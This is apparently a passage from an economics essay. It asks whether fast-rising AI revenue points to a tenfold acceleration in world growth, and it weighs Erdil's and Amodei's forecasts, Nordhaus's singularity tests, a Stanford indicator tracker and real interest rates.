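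Critics have also called the argument circular. If a company can earn $10 trillion a year only by building AGI, then anyone who extrapolates its revenue to $10 trillion has already assumed AGI. One critic compared this to seeing a puppy double in size in a few weeks and concluding that it must be a mutant, because on that trend it will soon be bigger than any normal dog can be.

Defenders replied that revenue growth measures how quickly AI is improving. They said the argument works without the word "AGI", because at the present rate AI would take over large parts of the economy within a few years. They also pointed out that we know puppies stop growing, while AI could in principle do all the work that people do.

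Revenue that companies have already earned is evidence, though the critics are right that future revenue is not. Suppose someone thought at the start of 2026 that AGI had a 20% chance of arriving by 2028. They also thought that OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue had a 60% chance of quadrupling during the year if AGI was coming, and a 20% chance otherwise. Now that revenue has more than quadrupled, they should raise their estimate of AGI by 2028 from 20% to 43%. Someone who thought a very useful coding tool could have produced the same sales without AGI would set the 60% and 20% closer together, and would change their estimate much less.

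### Twenty trillion dollars of remote work

Erdil based his threshold of $20 trillion a year, or 17% of GWP, on the wages people now earn for remote work, so displacement is the first thing to check. If AI companies charged the same as the workers they replaced, and those workers then did no other paid work, AI value added would rise by $20 trillion, but GWP would not change because other value added would fall by the same amount.

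If all the workers instead found new jobs in which they produced as much as before, GWP would rise by about 17%. If automation took eight years, that would add 2 percentage points a year to growth. If it took one year, the rise would be more than half the annual growth that a tenfold acceleration requires, but it would be a one-time increase in output.

Erdil's forecasts also show that we can learn little about growth from the level of revenue. He extrapolated the revenue of the chip company Nvidia, which had sold about $100 billion of AI chips in 2024. If its revenue kept growing at the same rate, roughly doubling every year, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. In the final year, it would rise by about $10 trillion, or 8.5% of today's GWP.

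Erdil thinks the growth rate would more plausibly fall by around 30% with each doubling of revenue. Going from $100 billion to $20 trillion takes between seven and eight doublings, so a growth rate that started at 100% would fall to about 7%. Revenue would then rise by about $1.3 trillion in the last year, or 1.1% of today's GWP. The other path also ends at $20 trillion but adds almost eight times as much to output in its final year.

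Nvidia's revenue is also a poor match for a threshold based on wages. Chips are a cost of providing AI, so customers could be paying $20 trillion a year for AI while chip sales were much lower. AI revenue, without double counting, would take about four years to grow from $236 billion to $20 trillion if it tripled every year, and a little over six years if it doubled.

Erdil does not expect such growth to continue for that long. In April 2025 he gave about a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years, and his median estimate was 20 years. By then, he calculates, $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. He expects growth to accelerate once companies can reinvest their higher output in far more AI workers than the number of people replaced. The $20 trillion does not include this reinvestment.

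### Trillions in revenue and double-digit growth

In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that AI might still be ten years from generating trillions of dollars in value. Amodei found it hard to imagine that there would not be "trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030". He later said, without giving a date, that AI might raise economic growth to 10% to 20% a year. That is three to seven times today's rate, which is less than a tenfold acceleration.

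His remarks about computing can be used to test whether the two forecasts are consistent. He estimated that the AI industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that the amount would roughly triple every year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. In a simplified example, he assumed that an AI company spending $100 billion on computing would have sales of $150 billion. At that ratio, AI revenue would be $4.5 trillion to $6.8 trillion in 2029, and the increase from 2028 would equal 2.5% to 3.8% of today's GWP.

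World growth of 10% would require AI to add 7 percentage points, which implies a value multiplier of about 2 to 3. Growth of 20% would require a multiplier of about 4.5 to 7. Earlier evidence suggested a multiplier between 1 and 5, so the lower growth forecast fits the revenue forecast well, while the higher one would require unusually large gains for users.

The fit is worse in the slowest case Amodei considered plausible, in which revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions of dollars in 2028 and the trillions in 2030. If it rose from $300 billion to $3 trillion over those two years, the increase would average 1.1% of today's GWP a year. World growth would be a little over 4% with a multiplier of 1, and 10% growth would need a multiplier of about 6. This case already looks too slow, at least if he meant the whole industry, since AI revenue is well above $200 billion at the end of 2026.

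Amodei also worried that growth might be 50% a year in Silicon Valley and places with close ties to it, and hardly faster than now elsewhere. If the rest of the world grew by 3%, those places would have to produce about 15% of GWP, more than half of what the United States produces, for world growth to reach 10%. For world growth to reach 20%, they would have to produce 36%, more than the whole United States does. With such uneven growth, world growth would probably stay below his forecast.

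He accepts that the size of the economy limits revenue. When he described Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth, he added that it could not go on forever because "the GDP is only so large". He also expects spending on computing to stop tripling every year once it makes up much of the economy, since the economy will grow far more slowly.

Amodei spent more cautiously than he forecast. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. Amodei said that if he bought enough computing for that much revenue and it turned out to be $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Fortune (2026) reported that he was confident that AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses" was close, but much less sure how many years later the revenue would arrive. Anthropic therefore bought less computing than it would need if its revenue kept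 growing at that rate.

### What to read beside revenue

Other economic measures can help show whether rising AI revenue is part of a wider acceleration. The most useful are total factor productivity, capital's share of income, investment and real interest rates.

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used several measures of this kind to test whether the economy was approaching a singularity, meaning a point after which advances in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly. He concluded that it was not near. A forum discussion, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, summarises six of his tests:

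- Productivity growth should speed up, but it was slowing down.
- The capital share should approach 100%. It was rising by about half a percentage point a year, so this would take roughly a century.
- Capital goods should become very cheap, but apart from computers their prices were falling slowly.
- The capital stock should grow relative to output, but it was slowly shrinking.
- Computers, software and other information capital should come to dominate the capital stock. Their share was rising, but at that pace this would take more than 100 years.
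- Wages should grow faster, but their growth was slowing.

One participant in the discussion thought the tests mainly showed that productivity was not accelerating and that the trends in capital were compatible with a singularity only in a hundred years or more. He considered both findings evidence against a singularity arriving soon. But he objected that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of recent data and made strong assumptions about how technological change would affect the economy.

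Some of the models discussed earlier conflict with these assumptions. Wages collapse after full automation in Korinek and Suh's simulation. In the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, growth explodes while the capital share stays at about 37%. A straight-line extrapolation of the capital share could therefore miss an acceleration. Nordhaus's test of the capital stock may even give the opposite of the right result, since 30% growth at a normal investment rate requires capital to be worth much less relative to output than it is now.

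The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates his tests. It drops the capital stock test because the ratio of capital to output could rise or fall. It also drops two hard-to-measure tests, on how easily capital can replace labour and on productivity growth that official statistics miss. The remaining three, on productivity, the capital share and information capital, are among its 12 American indicators.

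For each indicator, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019 and simulate how the indicator might have moved if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A recent value above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and a value between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence. In the results of 1 July 2026, two indicators show strong evidence, four show mild evidence and six are neutral. The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

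| Indicator | Finding | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Around its historical average | Neutral |
| TFP growth | No break from recent levels | Neutral |
| Capital share | Continuing its long rise | Strong |
| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | Continuing its long rise | Strong |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment | Back at its level of the early 2000s | Mild |
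| Ten-year real interest rate | High, but within its historical range | Mild |
| Growth in electricity generation | Slightly above average | Mild |

The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. Because the comparison is with 2010, an indicator can get a strong rating just by continuing a trend that began long before today's AI. The information-processing equipment share was also this high in the early 2000s, and no tenfold acceleration followed. Most models imply that if AI were already causing such an acceleration, TFP growth would have risen by now, but it hasn't.

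Investment and real interest rates could give an earlier signal because they depend on what people expect. Data-centre investment is already growing quickly, but it shows only that technology companies expect large AI sales. Real interest rates reflect expectations about the whole economy. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. In a common textbook model, the real interest rate rises by about one percentage point for each extra percentage point of expected growth in consumption per person. Someone certain of a tenfold acceleration would therefore want an extra return of more than 20 percentage points on their savings.

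American real interest rates are far below the level that 30% growth would imply, so bond investors evidently do not expect such growth over most of the next ten years. They could be wrong, and government borrowing can raise rates even when expected growth stays the same. But a forecaster who claims that AI revenue already makes a tenfold acceleration likely within a few years disagrees with most lenders.
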